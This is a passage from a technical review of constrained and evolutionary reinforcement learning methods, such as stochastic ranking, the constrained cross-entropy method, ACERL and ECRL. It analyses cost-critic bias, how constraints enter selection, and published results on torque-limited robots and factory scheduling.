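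The mechanism is less convincing, because each stored step includes its cost, whichever actor produced it. With λ = 100, a fast actor that earns 7.5 per step at a torque of 0.8 has a penalised reward of 7.5 − 80 = −72.5. A slower actor that earns 3 at a torque of 0.3 gets 3 − 30 = −27. A critic that learns accurately from both will assign the slower gait a higher value, even if nine-tenths of the data comes from the fast actor.

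Gaps in the data can still mislead the learner. If only fast, forceful actors reach a certain running posture, the buffer has no examples of gentle actions from that posture. The critic then estimates the value of those actions without data, and the policy moves towards whichever actions the critic rates too highly. The uneven weighting of states that Zheng and Cheng measured in unconstrained ERL adds to the problem. On this account, the population does harm by making the critic less accurate where the learner needs it, even though the objective still includes cost.

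Growing reward could also explain the rise in torque, at least for the smaller penalties. Raising torque from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the penalty per step by 0.4 at λ = 1, 4 at λ = 10 and 40 at λ = 100. Once HalfCheetah has learned to run, the extra force could easily add 0.4 to the reward per step, so a learner with a perfect critic would use it. The extra force might conceivably add 4, but it could not add 40, because the robot's total reward is about 7.5 per step. The rise at λ = 100 therefore points to an error somewhere in learning, most likely in the critic.

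An outdated penalty weight can't be the cause, since λ was constant in these runs. Underestimated cost is a possible cause. ECRL's learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards some randomness in its actions. Like TD3, it uses the lower of two critics' estimates. These critics predict the penalised reward, so using the lower estimate guards against underestimating cost as well as overestimating reward. If the penalised versions of ERL used the same learner, they had that protection too. It helps less when both critics are extrapolating to actions that the buffer does not contain.

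### Off-policy cost critics without a population

Critic error can be large even in ordinary constrained learners, which use no evolutionary search. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied SAC-Lag, which adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to SAC. On two example tasks, they compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

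They trace the bias to how the policy uses the critic. Suppose three actions have a true future cost of 25, and the critic estimates 22, 25 and 28. The errors average to zero, but a policy that reduces predicted cost picks the action rated 22. That estimate then enters the training target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps in the episode. Data from other policies makes the individual errors larger, which gives the policy more low estimates to pick from.

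Errors in estimated cost also do more damage than errors in estimated reward. If two actions are worth 90 and 80 and the critic predicts 110 and 100, the policy still picks the better one. But λ rises when cost is above a fixed limit and falls when it is below. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 28 and the estimate is 24, an update based on the estimate lowers λ when it should raise it. RCPO and the methods of Hu and colleagues avoid this error by updating λ with the cost measured in the environment, but an underestimate could still distort their policy gradient.

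Wu and colleagues corrected the bias by training several cost critics and using their average plus k times their standard deviation, which raises the cost estimate most where the critics disagree. With k = 0, which removes the correction, their method never reached a policy within the limit on two of the three tasks in that test. They also added a quadratic penalty on predicted violations to steady training, and without it reward and cost oscillated severely.

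*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies a similar correction in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains only on data collected by other policies. ERL's learner does explore, but it collects only a small part of its training data, so it is closer to the offline setting than an ordinary off-policy learner is. The bias is still a common diagnosis. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), for example, attributes the poor safety of most off-policy Lagrangian methods to underestimated cost.

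Swings in cost caused by a changing λ can also harm the critics. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a policy keeps crossing the cost limit, its critics train on few examples of good behaviour within the limit. Their experiments cover eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, five training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run. The mean cost of SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four tasks, and that of TD3-Lag, the equivalent method built on TD3, on three. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe using a PID controller for λ as a remedy for overshoot and oscillation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the PID versions of SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag still exceeded the limit on three and two tasks respectively.

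The result for SAC-Lag on HalfCheetah is the most relevant to ERL. After a million steps, the same number Hu and colleagues used, its cost was 195.3 ± 389.3 and its return was 3,322 ± 3,430. The constraint was on speed instead of torque. One run with a cost near 975 and a return near 10,000, alongside four with almost no cost and returns near 1,600, would produce almost exactly these figures. That would mean a single learner in that one run had violated the constraint for nearly the whole of each 1,000-step episode, even without a population that could have caused it to do so.

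Violations were larger under a tighter cost limit of 5. SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag each exceeded this limit on three of four tasks, and TD3-Lag reached a mean cost of 390 on Hopper.

Costs also varied widely around these averages. On one of Liu and colleagues' navigation tasks, TD3-Lag had a mean cost of 24.1, just under the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 22. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) addresses this by predicting a distribution of costs and adjusting λ according to the worst recent episodes.

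Training only on fresh data does not fully solve the problem either. Constrained policy optimisation, which uses fresh data and restricts the size of each policy change, exceeded the safety limit on six of Liu and colleagues' eight tasks, although it might have done better with more steps. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of this kind on nine planning, scheduling and control problems and found that the methods could handle some but not others.

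Much of the failure in constrained ERL can therefore be explained without the population. Fixed penalties worked for some robots but not others under PPO alone, and RCPO missed the torque limit on the same four robots with or without evolution. The best evidence for an effect of the hybrid is the late rise in torque at λ = 100, but Hu and colleagues did not run a matching test without a population. PPO with that penalty kept HalfCheetah's torque at 13.9%, but PPO also differs from their learner in using only fresh data, so the comparison does not isolate the population's effect.

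Training the same off-policy learner alone at λ = 100 would separate the two causes. If its torque also rose, the critic would be the cause with or without a population. If its torque stayed low, a second experiment could restore the population and vary the share of each batch that comes from the learner's own episodes, as Zheng and Cheng did for reward. Hu and colleagues instead changed the ranking in their evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL) so that selection depends on cost as well as reward.

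## Constraints in selection only

The selection half of a hybrid can enforce a constraint without a critic if its ranking includes cost. Two published methods do this with selection alone. The constrained cross-entropy method searches for navigation policies, and ACERL (adaptive constrained evolutionary reinforcement learning) trains a policy that schedules vehicles in a factory. Both run complete episodes and use only each episode's total reward and total cost.

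### Feasible policies first

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary cross-entropy method but choose the elites differently. Some earlier cross-entropy planners discarded every candidate that broke a constraint, which leaves no elites if all of them do. The new rule works even when no candidate is feasible. Each generation has five steps:

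1. Draw n policies from the Gaussian, run them, and measure the return and cost of each.
2. Set the number of elites, k, to a fixed fraction ρ of n, rounded up.
3. If fewer than k policies are feasible, take the k policies with the lowest cost.
4. If at least k are feasible, take the k feasible policies with the highest return.
5. Average the elites, giving each a weight proportional to its return, and move the Gaussian part of the way towards that average.

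The algorithm as printed has the inequality in step 4 the wrong way round, so code copied from it would pick infeasible policies.

This rule picks the same elites as a feasibility-first ranking, which places every feasible policy above every infeasible one, orders feasible policies by highest return, and orders infeasible policies by lowest cost. If there are three elite places and only two feasible policies, the rule selects both, plus the infeasible policy with the lowest cost.

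Suppose n = 10, ρ = 0.3 and the cost limit is 25, so there are three elites. Two policies are feasible, with costs of 22 and 24 and returns of 30 and 40. The policy with the next lowest cost has a cost of 27 and a return of 50. The other seven have costs between 30 and 60, and some have returns as high as 100. Since only two policies are feasible, the elites are the three with the lowest costs. Dividing each elite's return by their total of 120 gives factors of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. If a particular network weight is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in these three policies, its weighted average is about 0.22. If the old mean is 0.5 and the update moves it halfway to this average, the new mean is about 0.36.

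In a later generation, suppose five policies are feasible, with returns of 35, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The elites are now the policies with returns of 50, 55 and 60, and how far each policy is below the cost limit no longer matters. A policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 26 is not selected, although with a Lagrange multiplier of 1 it would have scored higher than all five.

Weighting the elites by return works slightly against the constraint while feasible policies are scarce. In the first generation above, the infeasible elite had the largest factor because it had the highest return. The effect can be much larger on tasks where the return J can be negative. The factors must be positive, so Wen and Topcu replace J with e^J on those tasks, and two elites whose returns differ by 3 then have factors that differ about twentyfold.

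### What the convergence theorem covers

Random sampling makes the Gaussian jump about from one generation to the next. If the steps shrink and the samples grow, the jumps average out and the search approaches a smooth path. Let η stand for the averages that define the Gaussian, namely the mean and mean square of each network weight. Wen and Topcu show that the long-run behaviour of the search matches that of the differential equation

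dη/dt = A(η) − η,

where A(η) is the return-weighted average of the same quantities over the elites. The Gaussian moves towards its elites, and it stops where choosing elites no longer changes the averages.

This movement also approximately climbs an objective. Let S(π) be 1 if policy π is an elite and 0 otherwise. With the set of elites held fixed, the path follows an uphill direction for the logarithm of

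L = E[J_R(π) S(π)],

where the expectation is over policies drawn from the Gaussian. The journal version, *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes this as turning the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a surrogate objective.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The Gaussian keeps some spread in every direction, and its parameters stay inside a bounded region.
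- The number of policies per generation grows without limit, at least as fast as some power of the generation number.
- The step size shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity.
- Returns and costs are bounded, and returns stay above some positive minimum.
- The cut-offs that separate elites from the rest are unique.
- A(η) changes continuously, and the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point.

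Switching between ranking by cost and ranking by return need not break continuity, because when exactly a fraction ρ of the policies is feasible, both rules select all the feasible policies and no others.

Under these conditions, the search converges with probability 1 to a set of points that a solution of the equation can keep returning to if it receives arbitrarily small pushes. Such a set can be a loop. If the equation's resting points are isolated, the search converges to one of them.

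Neither result guarantees that the search converges to a feasible point. Wen and Topcu note that it can end in a local optimum. When feasible policies are scarce, that optimum could be a local minimum of cost that is still above d. The theorem also sets no limit on cost before convergence. Its sampling condition is far from what ERL and CEM-RL do in practice, which is to use ten actors in every generation.

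### Navigation from infeasible starts

Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that moves for 30 steps near a goal region and a bad region and senses only what is close to it. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 30 units. In their four tasks, the constraint is a minimum level of success, which is equivalent to an upper limit on a negative cost.

| Task | What earns reward | Constraint |
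|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps in the goal or in a certain strip of the map | Reach the goal in at least half of episodes |
| 2 | Distance from the bad region at the closest point | Visit the goal in at least half of episodes |
| 3 | Same as task 2 | Average at least 5 steps in the goal |
| 4 | Same as task 1 | In at least half of episodes, visit the goal and never the bad region |

In tasks 2 and 4, the cost depends on the robot's whole path, not just its current state and action. A standard cost critic would therefore need extra inputs that record where the robot has been, while the ranking needs only a yes-or-no result at the end of the episode.

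The experiments compared the constrained cross-entropy method with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which has no constraint, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is TRPO's constrained version. Each experiment ran five times. The constrained cross-entropy method started from random infeasible policies and ended with feasible ones on all four tasks. CPO needed many more samples to find its first feasible policy or settled on an infeasible one, especially when the cost depended on the whole path.

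Starting from a feasible policy did not help CPO much. On task 1, CPO soon left the feasible region and then followed roughly the same course as from an infeasible start. The constrained cross-entropy method also left the feasible region early, but it returned much faster than from an infeasible start. This method is meant to produce a safe final policy, so it does not ensure safety during training, even when the search starts from a safe policy.

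On task 4, Wen and Topcu also gave TRPO a fixed penalty of 100 per unit of cost. Some runs produced infeasible policies, and others satisfied the constraint by a wide margin but earned less reward. The constrained cross-entropy method earned more than every feasible policy that TRPO or CPO found. Tessler and colleagues found the same difficulty with fixed penalties on robots with a torque limit. The ranking in the constrained cross-entropy method avoids this difficulty because, once enough policies are feasible, no reward can compensate for a violation.

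These results come from one small navigation problem. One of the paper's NIPS 2018 reviewers doubted that a single domain could establish an advantage over CPO and asked for tests on the MuJoCo robots that CPO's developers had used. The same reviewer asked why Wen and Topcu had not added a Lagrange multiplier to the ordinary cross-entropy method, with the search maximising penalised return while the multiplier changed slowly. The published experiments do not include that method. CPO differs from the constrained cross-entropy method both in how it searches and in how it handles the constraint, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

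### Ranks in place of a critic: ACERL

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* applies selection to scheduling transport on a factory floor, where tasks arrive during the day and vehicles can break down. At each decision, the policy chooses a vehicle and a dispatching rule, such as "earliest due date first", which assigns a task to that vehicle. The objective is to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last task finishes. The constraint limits tardiness, the average delay beyond the tasks' deadlines, to 50.

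Both quantities become known only when all tasks are complete. Every earlier step has a reward and cost of zero, so a critic would have to work out from one number per episode which assignments caused the delay. ACERL therefore does not use backpropagated gradients. Intermediate rewards are an alternative, but designing them requires knowledge of the particular factory, and they may not match the real objective.

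ACERL instead uses an evolution strategy, which keeps one policy and repeatedly tests noisy copies of it:

1. Add random noise to the policy's weights to make 256 actors.
2. Assign each actor one of eight training instances, each of which is a set of tasks and vehicles. The method favours instances that it has used less often and those where returns tend to fall well below the best so far.
3. Run each actor for one episode and record its makespan and tardiness.
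4. Rank the actors that ran on the same instance, using a version of stochastic ranking, and convert each rank into a fitness f.
5. Update the policy's weights θ and discard the actors.

The update is

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σᵢ fᵢεᵢ,

where n is the number of actors, α is the step size, εᵢ is the noise in actor i and σ is the scale of the noise. Suppose four actors have noise of +1.0, +0.4, −0.6 and −0.8 in one weight, and they rank in that order, with fitness values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The sum is 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.2. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.08, because the actors with positive noise ranked higher. This is an estimated gradient, but it comes from comparing whole policies and requires no derivative of the reward or cost.

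The ranking is called intrinsic because it compares actors only within an instance. A makespan of 1,850 may be excellent on one instance and poor on another, so a single ranking across instances would favour actors that happened to get easier ones. Step 2 uses only returns, so repeatedly exceeding the tardiness limit on an instance does not itself lead to extra training on it.

The paper also proves that the gradient estimate has a small bias, but the proof replaces the ranking with a smooth weighted sum of reward and penalty. The proof also requires σ to be extremely small. The network has 16,384 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so if the other constants in the condition equal 1, σ would have to be below about 0.000000014. Noise that small would hardly change any of the policy's decisions. The theorem does not show that training ends with a feasible policy.

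### How much did the constraint contribute?

The designers trained ACERL and several gradient methods for one million steps each, with five random seeds and 30 tests per trained policy. The closest comparison is RCPOM, which combines RCPO with a mask that stops the policy from choosing unavailable vehicles. The table shows how often four of the methods met the tardiness limit. A shift of ±5 means random noise of that size changed the task arrival times.

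| Instances | ACERL | RCPOM | Earliest due date first | Nearest vehicle first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 training instances | 100% | 60% | 86% | 51% |
| 8 unseen, ±5 | 97% | 63% | 73% | 58% |
| 8 perturbed, ±10 | 80% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| 8 perturbed, ±15 | 95% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| 8 perturbed, ±20 | 75% | 66% | 57% | 77% |
| 8 perturbed, ±25 | 84% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 8 perturbed, ±30 | 93% | 70% | 53% | 81% |

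ACERL did best in every row except ±20, where sending the nearest vehicle met the limit slightly more often. ACERL's success rate does not fall steadily as the noise grows, probably because each row has only eight instances, so one difficult instance can lower the rate by 12.5 percentage points. At ±20, ACERL's average tardiness exceeded the limit on two instances. Every method exceeded the limit on one of these, which suggests that the instance was unusually difficult.

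The eight unseen instances are altered copies of the training instances, so they are a mild test. In a harder test, ACERL was trained on seven of the training instances and tested on the first, which had been left out. Its average tardiness on that instance was 54.0, above the limit, compared with 29.5 when the instance was included in training. ACERL still came closest to the limit among the learned policies, but the earliest-due-date rule met it easily with 33.9. A policy that satisfies the constraint on all its training instances can therefore fail on a different kind of day at the same factory.

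The ablation study is the best evidence on what the constrained ranking adds. It replaced the fitness with three alternatives, of which only the weighted sum takes tardiness into account. It also compared the adaptive choice of instances with equal use of all instances and with random choice. These are the success rates on the eight unseen instances:

| Fitness | Adaptive | Equal | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
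| Intrinsic stochastic ranking | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Weighted sum of reward and penalty | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rank by reward alone | 93% | 91% | 82% |
| Reward alone, unranked | 82% | 80% | 82% |

With adaptive training, an evolution strategy that ranked actors by makespan alone met the tardiness limit 93% of the time on both the training and the unseen instances. Adding the constraint to the ranking raised this to 100% on the training instances and 97% on the unseen ones. RCPOM, which penalises tardiness, met the limit 63% of the time on the unseen instances. Most of ACERL's lead over RCPOM therefore comes from the evolution strategy and the use of ranks, and little of it from including cost in the ranking.

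Makespan and tardiness also tend to improve together, because vehicles that finish their work sooner are less likely to deliver late. By contrast, a torque limit on a running robot tends to conflict with speed, since more force usually makes the robot faster. Selecting for reward alone would probably satisfy that limit much less often, so ACERL's high success rates do not show how well its ranking would work when reward and constraint conflict strongly.

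With adaptive training, the weighted sum produced slightly lower average tardiness than the ranking on both the training and unseen instances, but it exceeded the limit more often. A weighted sum can keep rewarding reductions in tardiness on instances that are already well within the limit. The ranking compares two feasible actors by makespan, so it does not favor lower tardiness once both are below 50.

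### When constraints conflict with the task

Feasibility-first ranking places any feasible candidate above any infeasible one, even if the feasible candidate achieves nothing. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) examines this problem and proposes an alternative called TierCEM, which searches over action sequences instead of training a policy. It therefore needs a model that predicts where each sequence will lead. In the paper's navigation experiments, TierCEM plans eight actions, carries out four of them and then plans again.

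TierCEM puts the constraints in order of priority and filters the candidates one constraint at a time. Suppose avoiding an obstacle comes first and staying in a lane comes second. If 40 of 1,200 candidates avoid the obstacle but none of the 40 stays in the lane, the elites are those among the 40 that stray least from the lane. A candidate that hits the obstacle is excluded even if it stays in the lane. The designer can also treat progress towards the goal as a constraint and place it anywhere in the order.

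In the main navigation test, an obstacle blocked the lane, so reaching the goal meant breaking one constraint. The constrained cross-entropy method, adapted to plan actions, satisfied both constraints in all 20 runs but never reached the goal, because it stalled where staying still was safe. TierCEM with progress ranked first reached the goal in all 20 runs and broke only the lower-priority constraint. If both constraints are absolute, stalling is the right result, so this test shows a difference in what the two methods aim for.

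Another test suggests that putting safety first can cause stalling even when there is a safe way forward. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the obstacle to one side. With progress first and the obstacle second, TierCEM reached the goal in all ten runs without breaking either constraint, but it never reached the goal with progress last.

Results were mixed on a harder task, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. With 1,200 candidates per iteration and an exact simulator, the constrained cross-entropy method brought the block about as close to the goal as TierCEM did with almost no violations, whereas TierCEM left the lane during 65% of steps. When the goal was farther away, the constrained cross-entropy method kept violations below 4% but left the block 88 pixels from the goal on average, compared with 31 for TierCEM. With 300 candidates and a learned model, the distances were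 105 and 58 pixels, respectively.

Policy search faces a similar risk of stalling. A robot that barely moves uses little torque, so if most early policies are infeasible and the elites are chosen for low constraint cost, the elites may be policies that stand still. The constrained cross-entropy method goes back to ranking by return once enough policies are feasible, but by then the Gaussian may have narrowed around policies that hardly move. Starting with a wider Gaussian or adding a minimum return as a second constraint might prevent this, but neither Wen and Topcu nor the ACERL paper tested these remedies on walking robots.

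### The price in episodes

Both policy-search methods accept almost any cost that can be computed from a finished episode, even if it is not differentiable or split into steps. Feasibility-first selection also makes progress from an infeasible start, because it can prefer a cost of 40 to a cost of 60 when the limit is 25. If the cost is only a yes or no and every early policy fails in every episode, all the costs are equal and cannot be used to rank the policies.

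Neither method can assign credit or blame to individual actions. ACERL learns which weights matter only by averaging over many noisy copies of them. Each generation tests 256 random directions in a space of more than 16,000 dimensions. On average, these directions capture less than 2% of the squared length of any given gradient, so ACERL needs many generations to cover the rest.

ACERL ran 128 generations of 256 actors, or 32,768 episodes. This fits into one million steps only because an episode averages about 31 decisions. On a MuJoCo robot with 1,000-step episodes, the same number of episodes would take about 33 million steps. Hu and colleagues allowed one million steps for ERL with a torque penalty, which would cover fewer than four generations of 256 actors.

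Training time matters as well as the number of steps. ACERL trained in about 30 minutes, whereas the gradient methods took more than an hour for the same number of steps. Evaluations are also independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers. Selection alone is therefore attractive when simulation takes little compute and episodes are short, but less so when each episode uses a real machine.

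Wen and Topcu expected their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially with large networks, because it does not use past experience to predict how untested policies will perform. They suggested using it for short, low-level tasks within a larger plan. They also proposed using old data to estimate how new policies will perform. *Data Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* takes a related approach by adapting the cross-entropy method to off-policy learning.

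Another option is to learn a model of the environment and test candidates inside it. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does this for action sequences, using several neural networks to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. As Roldan Sanchez and colleagues describe it, the method chooses among feasible candidates by reward, or by lowest cost if none is feasible. Testing in a model requires fewer real episodes, but the cost is then predicted rather than measured. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues gave TierCEM's planner a model with an 80% error in speed, it planned safe routes but broke constraints in three of five runs.

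A critic is a third way to reuse past experience. ECRL uses a critic for its gradient learner and also uses cost to rank the population.

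## Constraints in both: evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL)

ECRL constrains torque in both halves of ERL. It penalises torque in the learner's reward, as RCPO-ERL does, and counts torque when it ranks the population. Hu and colleagues published it at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in August 2023. ECRL met the torque limit on three of their five simulated robots, while every other method met it only on Ant. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the method in turn, is the most direct published test of whether a constraint belongs in the critic, in selection or in both.

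### One generation, step by step

ECRL starts with a population of random actors, a SAC learner and two critics. Each actor has its own multiplier, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner's multiplier starts at 0.001. Every generation then goes as follows:

1. Each actor runs an episode. ECRL stores every step in the replay buffer with its reward r, its cost c and that actor's multiplier λ. The episode's average torque, J_C, goes into a separate constraint buffer, which holds 100 values.
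2. Stochastic ranking sorts the actors by their returns and their violations, φ = max(0, J_C − d)².
3. The elites survive unchanged. The other actors go through crossover and mutation.
4. The learner runs an episode, and ECRL stores its steps in the same way, with the learner's multiplier.
5. The critics train on batches of 512 stored steps, and the learner moves towards actions that they rate highly.
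6. The learner's multiplier rises or falls by the usual rule, with η = 0.00001.
7. The learner's weights replace those of the lowest-ranked actor. The multiplier in that place changes by η times the average excess over the limit in 32 values from the constraint buffer.

The critics' target in step 5 is

y = r − λc + γ(min Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)),

where the minimum is over the two critics and a′ is an action that the learner would take in the next state. The last term is SAC's bonus for randomness, with α = 0.1. The λ is the one stored with the step, so it belongs to whichever actor collected it.

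Squaring the violation in step 2 has no effect on these robots, because with a single constraint the actor with the larger excess also has the larger square. Squaring matters when there are several constraints, because ECRL adds up the squares. For example, an actor that exceeds two limits by 0.2 each has a total of 0.08 and counts as a lesser violator than one that exceeds a single limit by 0.3, which has a total of 0.09, even though the first actor's excesses add up to 0.4.

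At the end of training, ECRL returns the learner, not an actor from the population. The ranking can therefore influence the final policy only through the data in the replay buffer.

### Sorting with stochastic ranking

*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) introduced the ranking rule to avoid having to choose a penalty weight. A large weight, for example, can prevent the search from crossing an infeasible region to reach a better feasible one.

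Hu and colleagues use a procedure that resembles a bubble sort. It goes down the list of actors comparing neighbours and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. If both neighbours are feasible, the one with the higher return goes first. Otherwise, the procedure ranks the pair by return with a tolerance probability P_f, and the rest of the time it puts the one with the smaller violation first. It sweeps through the list as many times as there are actors.

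Take four actors with a torque limit of 0.4 and P_f = 0.45:

| Actor | Return | Average torque | Violation φ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 7,000 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| D | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0 |

The list starts in the order A, B, C, D. A exceeds the limit, so comparing A with B needs a random number. Suppose it is 0.62. Violation decides, and B moves ahead of A. The next pair is A and C. A draw of 0.20 makes return decide, so A stays ahead. For C and D, a draw of 0.81 makes violation decide, and D moves ahead of C. One possible set of draws gives these four sweeps:

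| Sweep | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B: violation, swap | A, C: return, keep | C, D: violation, swap | B, A, D, C |
| 2 | B, A: violation, keep | A, D: violation, swap | A, C: violation, swap | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | B, D: return, keep | D, C: return, swap | D, A: violation, keep | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | B, C: violation, keep | C, D: return, keep | D, A: violation, keep | B, C, D, A |

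With two elites, B and C survive, and the learner overwrites A. Ordinary ERL ranks by return, so it would keep A and C and overwrite D, which uses the least torque. A feasibility-first ranking would keep B and D. Stochastic ranking kept C, which is fairly fast and slightly over the limit, but different random draws could have kept A.

A fitness equal to return minus a weight times φ would also give the order B, C, D, A, but only for weights between 200,000 and 300,000. For weights below 25,000, it would give the same order as return alone. These ranges change with the population, so a weight that works in one generation may not work in the next.

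The ECRL pseudocode contains a slip in its sorting step. It compares the actors that originally held two neighbouring places instead of the actors that hold them now. Code that followed it exactly would repeat the same comparisons in later sweeps and leave the list unsorted.

### How much tolerance?

Setting P_f to 0 gives a feasibility-first ranking, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraint. Runarsson and Yao recommend a value a little below one half. They tested the method on 13 mathematical functions with an evolution strategy that kept the best 30 of 200 candidates, running it 30 times per function. At P_f = 0.45 it found the optimum in every run on six functions. At 0 it did worse than at 0.45 on six functions and about as well on the rest. At 0.475 it usually found better solutions than at 0.45, but on one function only 6 of the 30 runs found any feasible solution.

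Much of this success came from stochastic ranking itself. When the same evolution strategy instead used a penalty that grew during the run, it did worse on ten of the 13 functions.

The test functions return exact values, whereas on the robots ECRL estimates an actor's torque from one episode. The population is probably much smaller too, which weakens the preference for feasible actors. Suppose nine of ten actors are feasible and the tenth has both the highest return and too much torque. At P_f = 0.45, the tenth actor drops by about a fifth of a place per sweep on average, so ten sweeps move it down only about two places. If it started near the top, it could easily remain an elite. The size of its violation makes no difference, because every feasible neighbour has a smaller one.

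The sort's starting order therefore matters. Runarsson and Yao start each sort from a random order, but ECRL's pseudocode starts from the order in which the actors are stored. Hu and colleagues do not state their value of P_f, so it is unclear how strongly their ranking favoured low torque.

### Multipliers that barely move

An actor's multiplier only determines how heavily the critics penalise the torque in that actor's data. It has no effect on the actor itself, because the ranking uses return and torque, and the population takes no gradient steps.

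The multiplier hardly changes during training, because the learning rate is the same as in RCPO-ERL and even a thousand updates can add at most 0.006. With ten actors and a learner, the pseudocode's schedule of one update per generation gives about 91 updates, which add at most 0.0006. An actor's multiplier that starts at 0.5 stays near 0.5, and the learner's stays near 0.001. In Walker2D and Hopper, the robot can fall and end an episode early, which leaves time for more updates, but even one update per 100-step episode could add only 0.06.

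These figures are calculated from the paper's settings, not measured, and the paper does not plot the multipliers. The pseudocode may also omit repetitions. It trains the critics on one batch per generation, and 91 batches would be far too few to teach a robot to run. The program probably repeats the training step many times, and it may also repeat the update of the learner's multiplier. If it does, the learner's multiplier could grow much larger, but the actors' multipliers would still change very little if they are updated only at injection, as in the pseudocode. The implementation is public under the GitHub account HcPlu, and its update schedule determines which calculation applies to the learner.

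The multiplier moves faster in other constrained learners. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) uses a multiplier learning rate of 0.01 for its SAC and PPO baselines, a thousand times ECRL's. The rate alone is weak evidence, because the size of the cost and the number of updates matter just as much, and Tessler and colleagues used a smaller rate than ECRL's for RCPO. The change per update is a better comparison. In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, the RCPOM baseline has a rate of 0.0001, but tardiness can exceed its limit by 10 or more. An excess of 10 moves the multiplier by 0.001, over 150 times ECRL's largest possible step of 0.000006.

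### One critic for many penalties

The critics receive a state and an action but not the multiplier, so when actors with different multipliers take similar actions in similar states, the critics can only fit an average of their penalised rewards. Ten random multipliers between 0 and 1 average about 0.5. The learner's multiplier is 0.001, so including its data lowers the average across the buffer to about 0.45. If the multipliers hardly move, ECRL therefore behaves roughly like ERL with a fixed penalty of 0.45.

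With ten draws, chance alone could easily make that average 0.35 in one run and 0.6 in another, and which actors survive can shift it further. Hu and colleagues do not explain how a child produced by crossover gets its multiplier.

Averaging does more damage when actors behave differently. Suppose a forceful runner uses a torque of 0.8 and happens to have a multiplier of 0.05, while a gentle runner uses 0.3 and has a multiplier of 0.95. The penalty per step is 0.04 for the forceful gait and 0.285 for the gentle one, so the critics learn a larger penalty for the gentle gait, which is the reverse of what the constraint requires. These mismatches partly cancel out over a larger and more varied population, but elites can keep their multipliers for many generations.

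Injection produces a similar inconsistency. The learner's copy takes the multiplier of the actor it replaces, which could be 0.7, while the learner keeps its own multiplier of about 0.001. In the next generation, the same policy runs twice, once with each multiplier. If its torque is 0.5, the copy's steps enter the buffer with a penalty of 0.35 each, and the learner's steps with a penalty of about 0.0005 each.

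It is also unclear whose cost controls the learner's multiplier. The paper's text describes the update as using the population's latest episode costs, but the formula could refer to the learner's own cost. If ECRL averages over the actors and the learner, ten actors at a torque of 0.35 and a learner at 0.60 give an average of 0.37. This average is below the limit, so the learner's multiplier falls even though the learner's own cost is well above the limit.

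A separate cost critic would remove most of these problems, because data from every actor could train it without a stored multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a version of SAC in which the multiplier depends on the cost critic's prediction for the current policy at the start of an episode, so other actors' costs do not enter the average directly. A smaller fix would keep ECRL's critics but recompute every penalty with the learner's current λ.

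### Results on five robots

Hu and colleagues compared ECRL with ordinary ERL, ERL with a fixed penalty of 0.001, RCPO-ERL, RCPO without a population, and interior-point policy optimisation (IPO). IPO adds a term based on the logarithm of the remaining margin, d − J_C. This term falls steeply as torque approaches the limit, which discourages the policy from crossing it.

| Robot | Methods that met the limit | How ECRL compared |
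|---|---|---|
| Ant | All six | Return similar to RCPO, RCPO-ERL and ERL with the fixed penalty |
| HalfCheetah | None | Lowest violation |
| Walker2D | None | Lowest violation |
| Hopper | ECRL only | Only method within the limit |
| Swimmer | ECRL only | Only method within the limit |

Ant is a weak test, so the evidence for ECRL comes from Hopper and Swimmer, and from its smaller constraint violations on the two robots where every method failed.

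The comparison does not show that the ranking caused these improvements. RCPO, RCPO-ERL and the learner in ECRL all started with a multiplier of 0.001, but ECRL's critics also trained on the actors' data, with penalties hundreds of times larger. The stronger penalty alone could account for some of the lower torque. Hu and colleagues had already tested ERL with fixed penalties of 0.1 and 1, which lie on either side of 0.45, but the final comparison includes only the version with 0.001, whose negligible penalty made it a weak competitor on safety.

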